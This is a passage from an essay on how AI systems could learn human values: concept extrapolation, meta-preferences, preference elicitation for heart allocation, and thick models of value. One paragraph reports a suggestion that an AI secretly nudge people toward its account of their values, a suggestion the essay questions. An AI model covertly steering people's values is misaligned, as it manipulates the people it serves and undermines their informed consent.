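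Armstrong calls his later work on this problem "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the examples of extending "mass" to special relativity and "hot dog" to an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Physicists can test an extended concept of mass by measurement, but no such test exists for a moral concept. A learner can at least require that the extended moral concept still gives the right answer in settled cases, such as smuggled notes.

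One reader of the 2019 plan doubted that standard machine learning could do any of this, because extending a concept such as "good experience" to every possible mind requires philosophy, and nobody knows how to program that. Armstrong agreed that the methods weren't ready.

Short questions also make it hard for anyone to gain a new category. If the AI had questioned Wood before she met the group, it would have recorded that she felt intimidated and demeaned, which is useful. But no short question could have used a term she had never heard, and a long evening of talk with other women is the kind of influence the plan is meant to exclude. Armstrong accepts conditional preferences, such as "if I hear a convincing argument, I want to be persuaded by it", but only if a short stream of information could meet the condition without much risk of manipulation, so Wood's evening would probably not qualify.

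Armstrong also suggests that once the AI has a safe account of people's values, they might want it to nudge them subtly towards that account, because they are likely to rebel if a machine tells them what they really want. A reader replied that people who discovered the nudging would rebel more. Secret nudging would also be hard to reconcile with the endorsement standard, unless the person had agreed to it beforehand.

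### Asking about outcomes instead of decisions

An AI can avoid some disputed words by asking people what outcomes they want and working out the decisions itself. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried this for allocating donor hearts in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Earlier studies had usually asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues think such questions confuse means with ends, so they asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems.

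Each person saw two systems side by side, with six results for each: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of waiting patients who get a transplant, the same share for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and for biologically disadvantaged ones, and the distance hearts travel. They chose one system or said it was too close to call. The software fitted a weighted sum:

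u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The x's are the six results, each put on a scale from 0 to 1, and the w's are how much the person cares about each. The software asked up to 30 questions, choosing each one to narrow the range of weights that fitted the person's answers. If the range was still too wide, the person compared randomly sampled sets of results, and the software used their ranking to rule out more weights. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average. Life years had the largest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28, while distance had only 0.04.

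The weights predicted about 76% of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding answers that were too close to call. In a simulation with data from 2019, a policy designed to maximise the score under the average weights reached 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight. The current American policy reached 66%, but nobody had designed it for these weights.

In the published example, the screen showed a one-year survival rate of 53.5% on the waiting list for one system, with 2,324 deaths a year printed underneath. Showing both figures resembles DeKay's complete descriptions, which shrank the framing effect. But Zilberstein and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so their study doesn't show that answers about outcomes are steadier than answers about decisions. The labels also aren't neutral. "Disadvantaged" suggests that somebody deserves help, and a person might give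 the same figure less weight under the heading "patients with blood type O or many antibodies".

In the exam example, the AI could ask the student to compare two ways of running a course. In one, marks are three points higher on average, students have two more free evenings a week, and those who can't afford the software fall five points behind. In the other, none of this happens. The student can answer without hearing "cheating" or "optimising". However, people who call something cheating are partly objecting to how someone gets a mark, and a list of results leaves that out. A student who thinks it wrong to get round the purpose of an exam, even if nobody loses by it, can't express that view by choosing between the two courses.

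Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. Fricker mentions Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. Joe understands what is happening to him, but the police have no box for it on their form. A survey of working conditions in 1970 would likewise have had no row for sexual harassment, because nobody would have thought to add one without the concept.

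### Recording reasons

A learner could try to fill such gaps by asking people to explain themselves. Zilberstein and colleagues invited people to write down their reasons, and 13 did. The researchers gave these reasons and the earlier choices to language models, which predicted the ten further answers. The best model got 73.1% right, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. Models that also received the person's fitted weights did better, but got at most 79.2% right.

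With 13 people answering ten questions each, the gap between 79.2% and 82.3% is only four answers out of 130, so adding the reasons to the weights brought no visible benefit. The researchers report no run in which the models had the choices without the reasons, which would have shown whether the reasons helped at all. Reasons should be most useful when something new turns up, but this study didn't test that, because the ten questions covered the same six results as before.

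Edelman and colleagues think that written reasons and principles are too loose to rely on by themselves. In their example, a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, and the AI's instructions tell it to be helpful. Giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, and explaining the ideas but leaving the answers to the student could all count as helpful. They also doubt that preferences can be relied on, since a record of choices mixes values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction.

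The proposed "thick models of value" limit what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold, much as grammar rules out some strings of words without deciding what anyone says. In one method, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, rather than collecting labels such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" as a simple poll would. It records only the things they care about for more than their usefulness.

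Such a model can also represent one value as an improvement on another. The new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or it might be a broader value that settles a conflict, as respect for the listener might explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't. "Sexual harassment" does well by this test, because the older descriptions left out what the incidents had in common. For the exam, a broader value might be that marks should reflect understanding, with the same help open to everyone. The student could then draw a distinction that neither "cheating" nor "optimising" makes, accepting the software if the university gave it to the whole class and it got people to learn the material, and rejecting it otherwise.

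The grammar may affect the result more than Edelman and colleagues suggest. If it allows only things that people value for more than their usefulness, the interviewer might leave out the student's wish for better marks, because marks are mostly a means to a job. That omission would remove the main argument for the software before anyone had considered it. Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

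### Can anyone judge a frame without using another?

All these methods need a standard for judging descriptions, and people have to put that standard into words. Many students would probably agree that an AI should "respect their first reaction" but not that it should "let one loaded word decide for them", although for the student in the exam example these could be the same policy. Standards that use terms such as "accurate", "manipulated" or "on reflection" have the same problem. A critic can object that if every standard depends on a frame, the AI faces the same difficulty in choosing a standard as it did in choosing a description.

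Going back to plain choices doesn't avoid this. Edelman and colleagues point out that an AI could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so somebody has to choose which ones. To find out whether a person values integrity, the AI would have to ask about choices such as whether to tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, and it must already have some idea of integrity to pick those questions.

Armstrong's plan stops the regress by putting meta-preferences in order and letting each one affect only those below it. Without a rule like this, preferences can act on themselves. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is a simple principle, so it would strengthen itself. "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, so it would weaken itself. Armstrong leaves some of these cases unsolved. The ordering also has to start from a default method that the designers choose, and they could have chosen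 another.

Armstrong replies that the choice may not matter much, as long as every reasonable default avoids disaster. An AI that ended all human contact because contact is sometimes painful would go against so many ordinary preferences that any sensible way of adding them up should rule it out. This argument is persuasive for large mistakes, and it probably covers the stolen exam paper too. It doesn't help with the prediction software, where a meta-preference with a weight of 2 was enough to reverse the advice.

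Steiner's proposal partly solves this problem if people's views on how an AI should treat loaded words vary less with the phrasing than their views on the software do. But views can also be stable because of prejudice. For example, people in 1970 might have agreed under almost any wording that a woman in Wood's position had left for personal reasons.

Edelman and colleagues would look at the reasons for a change. People can ask someone who proposes a new description what the old one left out, and they can check the answer at least partly without accepting the new word. Wood's group could point to several women with the same experience. The adviser who says "cheating" can point to classmates without the software. The adviser who says "optimising" might answer that teachers called many harmless study aids cheating when they were new. People can look into both claims, but they must still decide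 how much each one matters. An AI could present both claims to the student before treating any verdict on the software as the student's own.
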